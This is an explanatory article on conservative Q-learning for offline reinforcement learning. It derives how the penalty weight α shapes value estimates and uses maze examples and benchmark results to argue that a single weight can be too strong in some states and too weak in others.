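# Uniform and state-dependent penalties in conservative Q-learning

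## Offline Q-learning and the conservative penalty

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Like other Q-learning methods, CQL estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring and favours the actions with the highest estimates. CQL adds a term to the training objective, the conservative penalty, which lowers the estimates for actions that the record does not support. A single number, the penalty weight α, sets the strength of this penalty in every situation, and many later researchers start from the objection that no single value is suitable for all situations.

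In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, observing the result, and adjusting. In many settings, this is too expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. A half-trained program cannot treat patients, but hospitals already have records of what doctors prescribed and how the patients fared. An offline algorithm learns only from such records. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, places this approach between econometrics and engineering, since the analyst works from a fixed dataset, as an econometrician does, but aims, as an engineer does, to find a rule that acts well.

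### A robot in a maze

A robot has to get out of a maze of square cells. Its **state** s is the cell it stands in. Its **action** a is a step in one of four directions, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The **reward** r is 1 for the step that takes it through the exit and 0 for every other step. A **policy** π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s.

The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a later reward count for less than the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, leaving the maze on the first step is worth 1, on the second step 0.9, and on the third 0.81. The **Q-value** Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions in s. The **advantage** of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it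 is than what the policy does in that state on average.

Q-values at neighbouring cells are tied together. Whatever a step is worth, it is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the cell it leads to. The **Bellman backup** turns this into an update:

> Q(s, a) ← r + γ · (largest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in the next state s′)

Suppose a straight corridor leads to the exit, its cells are numbered by distance from the exit, and every Q-value starts at 0. The first round of backups raises the value of the forward step to 1 in cell 1, the second raises it to 0.9 in cell 2, and the third raises it to 0.81 in cell 3, so the exit's reward spreads back through the maze one cell per round. A variant called actor-critic keeps a separate policy alongside the Q-values, trains it to prefer actions with high Q, and replaces the maximum in the backup with the average of Q(s′,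 a′) under the policy. The two variants behave alike for present purposes, because the average under a policy trained this way ends up close to the maximum.

A table can hold all the Q-values for a small maze, but a real robot with cameras and a dozen joints has far too many states for one. Researchers instead train a neural network to output Q(s, a), adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the backup. The network outputs a number for any state and action, including those absent from the data, for which a table would have only empty cells.

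In offline Q-learning, the learner cannot run its own trials. It learns from a log of several people driving the robot by remote control, in which each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The **behaviour policy**, written πβ, is the rule or mixture of rules that chose those actions. The learner doesn't need to know πβ in advance, because it can estimate it by counting how often each action appears in each state. Every driver went forward in the corridor, so πβ(forward | corridor) is close to 1. In the open hall, the drivers went in different directions, and πβ gives each direction a probability of about a quarter. An **out-of-distribution action** is one that the log rarely or never contains in a given state. The **coverage** of a state, or of a state-action pair, is the amount of data the log holds on it.

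### How untested actions inflate values

In cell 3 of the corridor, the log has many records of "forward" and none of "step into the wall". The true value of stepping into the wall is 0.729, because the robot loses one step and then continues to an exit worth 0.81. The network has never been trained to fit that value, so its estimate depends on how it generalises from other inputs. The estimate could be 1.3, even though no route through this maze can earn more than 1, and the log has no record of that action that would correct it.

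The backup for the forward step in cell 4 takes the largest Q-value in cell 3, which is now 1.3, so the step gets 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 instead of 0.729. In the next round, cell 5 gets 1.05 instead of 0.656. Both values are wrong, even though these cells have plenty of data, because they depend on the value of an action in cell 3 that nobody took. The policy follows the largest Q-value, so it learns to drive into the wall in cell 3.

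This can happen even when the errors are small and equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose three untested actions have the same true value and the network's estimate of each is independently off by 0.2, up or down with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the chance that at least one is too high is 7 in 8, and the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.15 on average. Taking the maximum therefore tends to select an overestimated action, and an actor-critic policy gradually drifts towards such actions too.

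An online learner recovers from this because the robot tries the wall, loses a step, and the next update lowers the value. Levine and colleagues explain that an offline learner gets no such correction, so its errors build up with each round of training. To illustrate this, they trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, on a fixed dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot's actual return first rose, then fell sharply as training went on. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so the cause was not ordinary overfitting.

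During training, the damage comes only from unrecorded actions, because the backup evaluates Q only at next states that some driver reached. Unrecorded states can become a problem only at deployment, when the trained robot may enter parts of the maze where no driver went.

### Constraining the policy

One way to prevent this problem is to keep the learned policy away from untested actions, and "away from" can be defined in two quite different ways.

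A **distribution constraint** keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy. It usually caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|s)/πβ(a|s)), at a small number. A **support constraint** allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with non-negligible probability. One way to express it is to require that π give near-zero total probability to actions whose πβ(a|s) falls below a small threshold.

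In the open hall, the behaviour policy takes each of the four directions with probability 0.25, so no action is out of distribution and a support constraint lets the robot always take the best one. Always taking one direction has a KL divergence of log 4, about 1.39, from the behaviour policy. A distribution constraint that caps the divergence at 0.1 therefore lets the robot take the best direction only about 46 per cent of the time. Levine and colleagues make the same point with a one-dimensional world in which the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left but the goal is to the right. A policy under a distribution constraint also steps mostly left and rarely reaches the goal, while one under a support constraint can learn to walk straight there. An **over-constrained policy** is one that a constraint holds so close to the data that it passes over better actions the data support.

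The support constraint may allow an action that a driver took twice in a thousand visits, and that action's value is then estimated from only two records.

TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), two later algorithms that stay close to the data, are now often compared with CQL, and Bista (2026) covers them alongside it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. TD3+BC takes TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, and adds a term to its policy update that rewards copying the recorded actions. IQL learns its values only from recorded actions, so its backups never evaluate unrecorded ones.

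### The CQL loss

CQL penalizes Q-values instead of constraining the policy directly. If the network's Q-values for untested actions are low, a policy that seeks high Q-values will avoid those actions.

The simplest version adds one term to the ordinary training objective. Choose some distribution over actions, μ(a|s), that favours the actions one is worried about, and lower the average Q-value under it. For recorded actions the Bellman error, the squared difference between Q and its backup, still holds the value in place. For unrecorded ones there is no such anchor and the value sinks. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α this produces a Q-function that lies below the true one for every state and action. It also lies a long way below, so they add a second term that raises the Q-values of the actions in the data. Write Eμ[Q(s, a)] for the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn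 from μ, and BQₖ(s, a) for the backup computed from the current Q-values Qₖ. The new Q-values then minimise

> α · mean over states s in the data of ( Eμ[Q(s, a)] − Eπβ[Q(s, a)] )
> + ½ · mean over records in the data of ( Q(s, a) − BQₖ(s, a) )²

The first line is the conservative penalty. Its push-down term, Eμ[Q], lowers the values of actions that are likely under μ, and its push-up term, Eπβ[Q], raises the values of recorded actions. If μ and πβ are the same, the two terms cancel. The second line is the standard Q-learning objective, and α sets the relative weight of the two lines.

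On hopper-medium, a dataset of a simulated one-legged robot controlled by a half-trained policy, adding the push-up term to the push-down term cut the underestimate of the policy's value from 157 to 7.5. It also raised the average return from 1,028 to 1,866, in the simulator's own units. On a dataset that mixed half-trained and expert control, the returns were nearly equal (3,610 without the push-up term and 3,628 with it).

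What should μ be? The actions that cause harm are those with high Q-values, because those are the ones the maximum selects. So the penalty should fall on them. Kumar and colleagues let μ be the distribution that maximises Eμ[Q(s, a)] plus the entropy of μ, a measure of how spread out it is. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and substituting it back turns the penalty into

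> α · mean over s of ( log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Eπβ[Q(s, a)] )

This is the version most people mean by CQL, and Kumar and colleagues call it CQL(H). The first part, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation to the maximum and no longer contains an explicit μ. The second part needs only the recorded actions, so the algorithm never has to fit a model of the behaviour policy.

How closely the log-sum-exp follows the maximum depends on the scale of the rewards. Each action's share of the push is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. In the maze, with Q-values of 0.9 for one action and 0.5 for the other three, the shares are nearly even: the top action gets 33 per cent and each of the others 22 per cent. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes the values to 9 and 5 and raises the top action's share to 95 per cent. The best policy is the same in both mazes, but the penalty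 works differently, so a value of α that suits one may not suit the other.

One can compute the sum exactly when actions are discrete. For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten actions drawn at random and ten drawn from the current policy, weighted to correct for how they were drawn. This estimate becomes noisy when there are many joints, so they also offer a variant, CQL(ρ), that keeps μ near the previous version of the policy.

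The training loop is that of an ordinary actor-critic algorithm with one line changed:

1. Draw a batch of records (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
2. Compute the backup for each record: r plus γ times Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy. The Q-learning variant uses the best a′ instead.
3. Take gradient steps that change the Q-network so as to reduce the loss above, penalty included.
4. Take gradient steps that change the policy so as to raise Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) for its own actions in the recorded states. The log term comes from SAC and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single action.
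5. Repeat, for a million gradient steps in the benchmark experiments.

Kumar and colleagues report that adding the conservative penalty to an existing SAC implementation takes about twenty lines of code. They change one setting, making the policy's learning rate a tenth of the Q-network's, because their analysis of the full loop (Theorem 3.3) assumes that the policy changes slowly between updates.

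### One step of the update

What the penalty does to a single Q-value has an exact answer when a table holds the values, so that each Q(s, a) is free to move independently. Take one state and one action. After division by how often the state occurs in the data, which is a common factor in both lines of the loss, the part of the loss that involves Q(s, a) is

> α · ( μ(a|s) − πβ(a|s) ) · Q(s, a) + ½ · πβ(a|s) · ( Q(s, a) − BQₖ(s, a) )²

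At the minimum the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is zero:

> α · ( μ(a|s) − πβ(a|s) ) + πβ(a|s) · ( Q(s, a) − BQₖ(s, a) ) = 0

Dividing by πβ(a|s), and setting μ equal to the learned policy π, gives the one-step result:

> Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = BQₖ(s, a) − α · ( π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1 )

The new value equals the backup minus a correction that depends on the ratio of the action's probability under the policy to its probability in the data, πβ(a|s). The value falls below the backup when this ratio exceeds 1 and rises above it when the ratio is less than 1. The derivation requires πβ(a|s) to be positive, as Kumar and colleagues assume throughout. If an action never appears in the data, the squared term vanishes and its value in a table would fall without limit. In a network, only the effect of other inputs on the shared parameters limits the fall.

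In this example, the robot can go left or right at a junction, and the learned policy goes right with probability 0.8. The table shows the change in each Q-value for two different logs.

| Data at the junction | Action | πβ | π | Change in Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine drivers in ten went left | left | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.78α |
| Nine drivers in ten went left | right | 0.1 | 0.8 | −7α |
| Half went each way | left | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.6α |
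| Half went each way | right | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6α |

The policy and α are the same in both cases. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the value of the junction falls by 5.44α under the first log and by 0.36α under the second, about a fifteenth as much. The same α can therefore lower values by different amounts, because the ratio already makes the penalty larger where the data are narrow.

However, the correction does not depend on the amount of data. The state's frequency cancels in the derivation, so a junction with ten records gets the same correction as one with ten thousand if the proportions of actions match. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues suggest weighting the Bellman error by the number of records n(s, a). This changes the correction to α(μ(a|s) − πβ(a|s))/n(s, a), which shrinks as records accumulate. Their experiments use the unweighted version.

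### The lower bound on the policy's value

The average drop in value that the junction example computed has a name and a general formula. For a policy π in state s, let

> DCQL(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1 )

DCQL(s) equals Σₐ (π(a|s) − πβ(a|s))²/πβ(a|s), the chi-squared divergence between the learned policy π and the behavior policy πβ. Each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical at s. Each update therefore lowers the value of the state by α · DCQL(s) on average, even though some individual Q-values go up.

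These drops accumulate over the future, because each backup draws on later states that have had their own drops. Theorem 3.2 in the CQL paper adds them up. Let V̂(s) be the value that CQL estimates for the policy and V(s) its true value. With high probability, for every state in the data,

> V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · [ (I − γP)⁻¹ DCQL ](s) + [ (I − γP)⁻¹ err ](s)

P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, and multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ sums a quantity over all future steps with discounting. The term err(s) is the sampling error, which arises because the log is finite and its rewards and transitions differ somewhat from the true averages. It equals C · Rmax / ((1 − γ)√n(s)), where n(s) is the number of records in state s, Rmax is the largest possible reward, and C is a constant that depends on how noisy the maze is and on the chosen confidence level.

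In words, the estimated value lies below the true value by a margin that grows with α and with the policy's distance from the data, apart from an allowance for sampling error. If α is large enough for the first correction to outweigh the second, CQL never overstates how good its policy is. The sufficient size is

> α > ( C · Rmax / (1 − γ) ) · max over states s of 1 / ( √n(s) · DCQL(s) )

Because the condition takes a maximum over states, the state with the least data, or the one where the policy has hardly moved from the data, determines the α required for the entire maze. Where the policy matches the data exactly, DCQL(s) is zero and no finite α satisfies the condition. The required α falls with more data, and with unlimited data any positive α is enough.

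The guarantee applies to the average Q-value over the policy's actions, so individual Q-values can still be too high, as with the left turn in the table above. The guarantee also assumes that the Q-values are stored in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear models and, under strong assumptions, to some neural networks, but leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks open.

For deep networks, Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning compares the value that each method predicted for its own policy with the discounted return the policy earned. CQL's predictions were too low on all three hopper datasets, by 43, 11 and 7. A standard defence against overestimation is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest of their outputs. On hopper-medium, this overestimated the return by about 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with twenty. BEAR, an earlier method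 that approximates a support constraint by comparing samples from the learned and behaviour policies, overestimated by only 4 on hopper-medium but by 1,399 on hopper-mixed. Three datasets from one simulated robot are a narrow base, but the contrast is large enough to leave little doubt about the direction of the difference.

### The widened gap and the penalised return

A low estimate of the policy's value would be of little use if CQL lowered all actions alike, because the ranking of actions decides what the robot does. Theorem 3.4 addresses the ranking. Under the behaviour policy the one-step corrections average to zero:

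> Σₐ πβ(a|s) · ( μ(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1 ) = Σₐ μ(a|s) − Σₐ πβ(a|s) = 1 − 1 = 0

So the update leaves the average value of the data's actions where the backup put it, and lowers the average value of the actions that μ favours. The gap between them widens by α times the drop. For α large enough,

> Eπβ[Q̂(s, a)] − Eμ[Q̂(s, a)] > Eπβ[Q(s, a)] − Eμ[Q(s, a)]

where Q̂ is the learned value and Q the true one at the same stage of training. CQL, in other words, exaggerates how much better the data's actions are than the others. "Large enough" means that the widening must outweigh whatever errors the previous round of backups brought in, and the errors that count are those that favour μ's actions over the data's. (The published proof prints this condition with μ and πβ the other way round in the numerator; the algebra gives the order described here.)

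Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks by comparing the Q-value of each recorded action with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. The highest random-action value was generally lower than the recorded action's under CQL but higher under BEAR. On hopper-expert, where the data come from a few near-identical expert runs, BEAR's excess kept growing until the policy's performance collapsed. This supports constraining the values directly. BEAR controls which actions enter the backup, but its network still gave some untested action a higher value than the expert's, and the policy was trained on those values.

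Theorem 3.5 restates the whole procedure as an optimisation over policies. Let M̂ be the maze as the log describes it, with transition probabilities and rewards equal to their recorded frequencies and averages, and let J(π, M̂) be the discounted return of a policy in that reconstructed maze. The policy that maximises CQL's estimated value is the one that solves

> maximise over π:  J(π, M̂) − ( α/(1 − γ) ) · average of DCQL(s) over the states that π visits in M̂

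The one-step result is an ordinary backup with the reward r replaced by r − α(π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1). Running CQL therefore amounts to solving the recorded maze with a penalty on each step, and the average penalty in state s is α · DCQL(s).

If a policy always takes one action in a state, and the data contain that action with probability p, then DCQL(s) = 1/p − 1. This is 0.11 for p = 0.9, 3 for p = 0.25, and 99 for p = 0.01. Suppose the robot is five steps from the exit in the open hall, where the drivers took each direction a quarter of the time. Going straight out earns 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The penalty is 3α at each step, or 12.3α in total after discounting. With α = 0.01 the total is 0.12, and the direct route is still well worth taking. With α = 0.05 it is 0.61, which cancels almost all of the return.

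Every direction in the hall has ample data, so a support constraint would not penalize any of them. CQL's penalty depends on action probabilities, so in practice it acts as a soft distribution constraint, even though the code never computes a distance between the learned policy and the behavior policy. It penalizes rare actions most, but it also penalizes a policy that strongly favors one common action over others.

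Kumar and colleagues derive a safety result from this equivalence. Under their Theorem 3.6, with high probability, the learned policy does at least as well in the real maze as the behaviour policy, up to a shortfall. The sampling-error part of the shortfall grows where the policy visits states with few records and strays far from the data there. The policy's gain in return within the recorded maze offsets this part.

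### Tuning α by a Lagrangian

The theorems require α to exceed a threshold that nobody can compute, because it depends on unknown constants. Kumar and colleagues tried two practical approaches, the first of which is to fix α in advance. They set it to 5.0 on the robot tasks. On Atari video games they used only fixed values, 4.0 with 1 per cent of the available data and 1.0 with 10 per cent, which is consistent with the theory's prediction that less data calls for a larger α.

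The second route lets training set α. Instead of a weight, the user chooses a budget τ for the size of the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average value of recorded actions:

> minimise over Q, maximise over α ≥ 0:
> α · ( mean over s of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Eπβ[Q(s, a)] ] − τ ) + Bellman error

This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, with α as the multiplier. While the gap exceeds τ, the bracket is positive and the maximisation raises α, which strengthens the penalty and shrinks the gap. Once the gap is below τ, the bracket is negative and α falls towards zero. In code, this adds one gradient step on α per round.

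It helped most on the hardest tasks. On three datasets from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, the success rate rose from 0.21 to 0.53, from 0.02 to 0.15 and from 0.05 to 0.14. The gains on the running tasks were mostly modest. The exception is hopper-mixed, with an average return of 1,866 compared with 1,003 for the fixed weight. The 1,866 is suspicious because it is identical to the figure for hopper-medium in the same comparison, and elsewhere the same authors report 1,563 for CQL on hopper-mixed, which is still higher than the fixed weight's return.

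The user still has to pick τ, and the choice matters a great deal. Kumar and colleagues used 10 for the running tasks and 5 for datasets of human demonstrations. With τ = 2, the penalty weight climbed, sometimes into the millions, and the Q-values fell as low as minus a million. With τ = 10 on the human demonstrations, the penalty was too weak in several cases, and the Q-values diverged upwards past a million. They chose 10 and 5 by checking the predicted Q-values for recorded actions, without running the robot, as an offline method requires.

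α changes during training, but at any moment it is still a single number, the same for the corridor and the hall, because the budget applies to the mean gap over states. If half the states in the data have a gap of 0 and the other half a gap of 20, the mean is 10, which exactly meets a budget of 10, so α does not change.

### What CQL achieved in 2020

Kumar and colleagues ran most of their tests on D4RL, a public benchmark of fixed datasets for simulated robot tasks. D4RL normalises scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In three of the tasks, a simulated body (halfcheetah, hopper or walker2d) has to run, and each task has several datasets. Some come from a single random, half-trained or expert policy. The "medium-expert" and "random-expert" datasets each combine data from two policies, and "mixed" contains what an agent recorded while it was still learning.

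CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on the single-policy datasets and often far outperformed them on the combined ones. The comparison included plain SAC, behavioural cloning (BC, which imitates the recorded actions), BEAR, and two versions of BRAC, which penalises the policy's distance from the behaviour policy. The table compares CQL(H) with the best of these on each dataset.

| Dataset | Best other method | CQL |
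| --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 51.7 (BEAR) | 62.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 (BC) | 111.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 11.3 (BC) | 98.7 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 53.0 (SAC) | 92.5 |
| hopper-random-expert | 11.1 (BRAC-v) | 110.5 |
| walker2d-random-expert | 2.7 (BRAC-v) | 91.1 |
| halfcheetah-mixed | 45.9 (BRAC-v) | 46.2 |
| hopper-mixed | 25.3 (BEAR) | 48.6 |
| walker2d-mixed | 11.3 (BC) | 26.7 |
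| antmaze-umaze | 73.0 (BEAR) | 74.0 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 70.0 (BRAC-v) | 84.0 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 (all) | 61.2 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 8.0 (BEAR) | 53.7 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 (all) | 15.8 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 0.0 (all) | 14.9 |

Each score averages four training runs with different random seeds. In the published table, all five rival methods have exactly the same scores on walker2d-medium-expert as on walker2d-mixed. Someone almost certainly copied one row into the other, so the margin on one of those two datasets is unreliable. The overall pattern does not depend on that margin, because the gains on the random-expert data are large for all three simulated robots. Those datasets are hard for imitation and for methods that stay close to the average behavior in the data, since most actions near a mix of random and expert behavior are bad.

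AntMaze is a physical version of this section's running example, and it shows why it is useful to learn Q-values from a fixed log. Few recorded runs, if any, lead efficiently from the start to the goal. One run may cover the first half of a good route and another the second half, so a learner has to join them. Backups can do this by carrying the goal's value back along the second run to the cell where the two cross, and from there back along the first. Imitation cannot, and behavioural cloning scored zero on all four of the larger mazes. Earlier Q-learning methods hardly did better. CQL's scores of 15 and 16 on the largest mazes were low, but no other method scored above zero there.

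The result also depended on which form of the penalty Kumar and colleagues used. CQL(ρ), the variant that keeps μ near the previous policy, scored 4.6 on antmaze-medium-play, while the log-sum-exp version scored 61.2. The order sometimes reversed on demonstrations from people controlling a simulated robotic hand with 24 joints. On the pen-turning task, CQL(ρ) scored 55.8 and the log-sum-exp version scored 37.5.

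## Why one weight can be too strong in some states and too weak in others

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when they merge onto a motorway, some do it quickly and safely while many others hesitate or cut in dangerously. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce the **heteroskedastic dataset**, in which the variety of recorded actions differs greatly from state to state. A policy learned from such a dataset should stop at the light and merge as the better drivers do. CQL applies the same penalty weight α in both states. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how that can go wrong.

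### A hallway and a room

If the discount factor is zero, only the immediate reward counts and each state becomes a separate problem. Under Theorem 3.5, CQL then picks the policy in each state that maximizes the estimated reward minus α · DCQL(s).

Suppose each state offers two actions. The drivers took the first with probability b, the learned policy takes it with probability p, and Δ is its estimated advantage over the other action. Each unit of probability that moves onto the first action adds Δ to the estimated reward. The divergence is (p − b)²/b from the first action plus (p − b)²/(1 − b) from the second, which add up to (p − b)²/(b(1 − b)). CQL therefore maximises

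> Δ · p − α · (p − b)² / (b(1 − b))

and setting the derivative to zero gives

> p = b + Δ · b(1 − b) / (2α)

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, p stops at 0 or 1.

The first state is a narrow hallway with 50 records in the log. In one of them the driver steered into the wall, so b = 0.02. Hitting the wall is actually worth 2 less than going forward, but a sensor fault corrupted the reward in that record, so the learner estimates that hitting the wall is worth 3 more. The second state is a wide room with 1,000 records. Drivers took a shortcut in 100 of them, so b = 0.1. With that many records, the learner correctly estimates that the shortcut is worth 1 more than the alternative.

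| Penalty weight | Hallway: probability of hitting the wall | Room: probability of taking the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (the drivers) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| α = 1 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.61 | 1 |

With α = 1, the robot is fairly safe in the hallway but takes the shortcut only slightly more often than the drivers did. With α = 0.05, it always takes the shortcut but drives into the wall six times in ten.

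Intermediate values of α do not help. The policy's shift away from the data is 0.09/(2α) in the room and 0.0588/(2α) in the hallway, so the room's shift is 1.53 times the hallway's for any α, until one of the shifts reaches its limit. α must be at least 0.37 to keep the probability of hitting the wall at or below 10 per cent, and the robot then takes the shortcut only 22 per cent of the time.

Suppose the robot passes through each state once, gaining 1 whenever it takes the shortcut and losing 2 whenever it hits the wall. Copying the drivers earns 0.06 on average, α = 1 earns 0.05, and α = 0.05 loses 0.22. The best single weight is infinitely large, which means pure imitation. A weight of 1 in the hallway and 0.05 in the room would earn 0.90. If the robot lost only 1 for hitting the wall, the best single weight would be 0.05, which would earn 0.39. The best single weight therefore depends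 on the true loss from hitting the wall, which the learner has estimated wrongly.

### The penalty already varies by state

The same weight has different effects in different states. In the formula for p, the factor b(1 − b) is 0.0196 in the hallway and 0.09 in the room, so for the same Δ the hallway policy moves only about a fifth as far from the data. If the learner had estimated Δ = 1 in both places, α = 0.05 would have given the wall a probability of 0.22, while the shortcut's probability would still have been 1. The penalty is strongest where nearly all the drivers did the same thing, which is where a strong penalty is desirable.

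Even when α is constant, CQL's correction α(π/πβ − 1) can be many times larger in one state than in another, as the earlier junction example showed. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) overlook this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* when they write that a constant α changes CQL's values to the same extent at every state-action pair.

Sometimes this built-in variation is enough. If one driver in a thousand had hit the wall, instead of one in fifty, and the learner had still estimated Δ = 3, the probability of hitting the wall with α = 0.05 would be 0.03, and a single weight would work well in both states. A single weight fails only when an action is rare enough for the learner to misjudge it badly but common enough that the penalty does not suppress it. A large overestimate makes this worse because the estimated gain counteracts the penalty.

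As in the one-step update, the penalty does not depend on the number of records, even though a hallway with 50,000 records would hardly ever produce an error as large as 3. One faulty reward there would have little effect among a thousand others.

With more than two actions the solution has the same form. The policy gives each action its probability in the data multiplied by

> 1 + ( Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions in s ) / (2α)

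as long as none of the results is negative. The learned policy thus scales each recorded probability up or down, and α sets how strongly it does so in every state.

### The state with the least data sets the weight

The condition on α in Theorem 3.2 does depend on the number of records. The weight that Kumar and colleagues require is proportional to the largest value of 1/(√n(s) · DCQL(s)) over all states in the data.

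Suppose the policy is equally far from the data in two cells, one with 25 records and the other with 10,000. The factor 1/√n is 0.2 for the first cell and 0.01 for the second, a 20-fold difference. If a weight of 0.05 is enough for the well-covered cell, the thinly covered one needs a weight of 1. Because the condition takes the maximum, both cells get 1. In the two-state example, the robot always took the shortcut at a weight of 0.05 and hardly ever took it at a weight of 1.

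The maximum runs over every state in the log, including states that the learned policy seldom visits. Adding 25 records from a side passage to a log of a million can raise the required α for the whole maze, although nothing about the other cells has changed. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) likewise criticizes fixed penalties in general for ignoring how well the data cover each state.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller α may also keep the estimates low. It also concerns the accuracy of the value estimates and does not directly address the robot's performance. Theorem 3.2 holds the policy fixed, while in training the policy responds to α. In the two-state example, the divergence equals Δ²b(1 − b)/(4α²) until p reaches its limit. Raising α from 0.05 to 1 makes the hallway's divergence 400 times smaller, so the total penalty α · DCQL falls 20-fold instead of rising.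 A suitable α therefore cannot be found just by raising it until the condition holds. The condition does show that the weight that guarantees low estimates for a given policy can differ greatly between states, and that a single weight has to match the highest of them.

### The maze experiment

Singh and colleagues studied this problem in a 24 × 16 grid maze in which narrow hallways connect wide rooms. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. They built the log from a mixture of policies that visited all cells about equally often, so the cells differ only in the variety of actions recorded there.

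In the hallways, the behaviour policy always moves towards the goal. In the rooms, it mixes random movement with a policy that heads away from the goal. If the way out of a room is down, the recorded action is up 80 per cent of the time, and each other action appears about 5 per cent of the time if the remainder is evenly spread. To escape, a learner must therefore copy the data closely in the hallways but strongly prefer a rare action in the rooms.

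Singh and colleagues trained CQL and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. AWR has a temperature setting that plays a role similar to α, with higher values keeping the policy closer to plain imitation. They tuned both methods by running the learned policies in the maze, which gave the methods an advantage they would not have in real offline learning.

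Neither method reached the goal at any setting tested. At the best settings, both policies copied the misleading behaviour in the rooms too closely and got stuck there. With a weaker constraint, the policies hit the hallway walls more often and spent much of their time in one hallway. With a stronger one, they rarely reached the third hallway. AWR with a temperature of 0.1 moved quickly into the third region of the maze but got stuck in the last hallway it reached. At 1.0, it reached that hallway less often.

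The only reward is at the goal, so every failed run scores 0, however far the agent got. Singh and colleagues therefore judged the sweeps by maps of where each policy spent its time. These maps show the two opposite failures, but they don't measure how much worse one setting was than another.

The simple theory does not predict the hallway failure. In a table, any positive α would rule out an action that never appears in a state. The drivers in the two-state example hit the wall once in fifty visits, but in this maze the behaviour policy never left the hallway's path. The failure most likely comes from how the maze's cells are represented. Singh and colleagues described each cell by 50 random numbers and then smoothed these across neighbouring cells, so adjacent cells have similar numbers even where the right action differs. They chose this deliberately, because it often leads Q-learning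 to generalise wrongly. A high value learned for "left" in a room can then carry over to "left" in the hallway beside it, and a weak penalty does not remove it.

Singh and colleagues argue that with only one state, a well-chosen α lets CQL move as far as it should from the behaviour policy towards the best recorded action. The difficulty arises when several states have to share one α. In the two-state example, any α up to 0.05 solves the room on its own, and any sufficiently large α solves the hallway on its own.

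Their own method, a modified CQL that changes which actions the penalty pushes down, succeeded in 80 per cent of runs while still using a single α. The experiment therefore shows that standard CQL failed at every weight they tried, and that the maze could be learned from this log. It did not include CQL with one weight for rooms and another for hallways, which would have directly tested whether varying the weight solves the problem. The NeurIPS version of *ReDS* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) keeps the general claim that methods based on distribution constraints fail on such data.

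### Uneven coverage

Every cell in Singh and colleagues' maze has about the same amount of data. Jiang and colleagues instead study datasets in which the amount varies enormously between states. They model each state's share of the records with a power law, so a few states get most of the data and many others get very little.

The example is a grid of four rooms, with a single open cell between neighbouring rooms. The agent starts in the first room and earns 10 for reaching a goal in the last. The log comes from a controller that heads for the goal and chooses the correct action with a probability that rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent along the way. The first room therefore has many records of mostly poor actions, and the last room has few records of nearly perfect ones.

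With α = 5, CQL learned to leave the first room but failed in the last. With α = 20, it succeeded in the last room but failed to leave the first, because it copied the aimless movement there too closely. The same two failures occurred in the maze. In this log, the thinly covered states are also the ones with the most consistent data, so the example cannot separate the effects of coverage and consistency. Jiang and colleagues also show only two weights, so a weight between 5 and 20 might have solved the whole grid.

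Jiang and colleagues then trained CQL on versions of AntMaze with increasingly uneven coverage. The score fell steadily as the imbalance grew, and on the most uneven dataset CQL failed completely. Another possible explanation, besides the fixed weight, is that training draws records uniformly from the log, so the network seldom trains on rare states. When they tracked 500 state-action pairs near the start and 500 near the goal, the Bellman errors stayed larger near the goal, where data were scarce. Changing the penalty weight would not by itself give those states more training.

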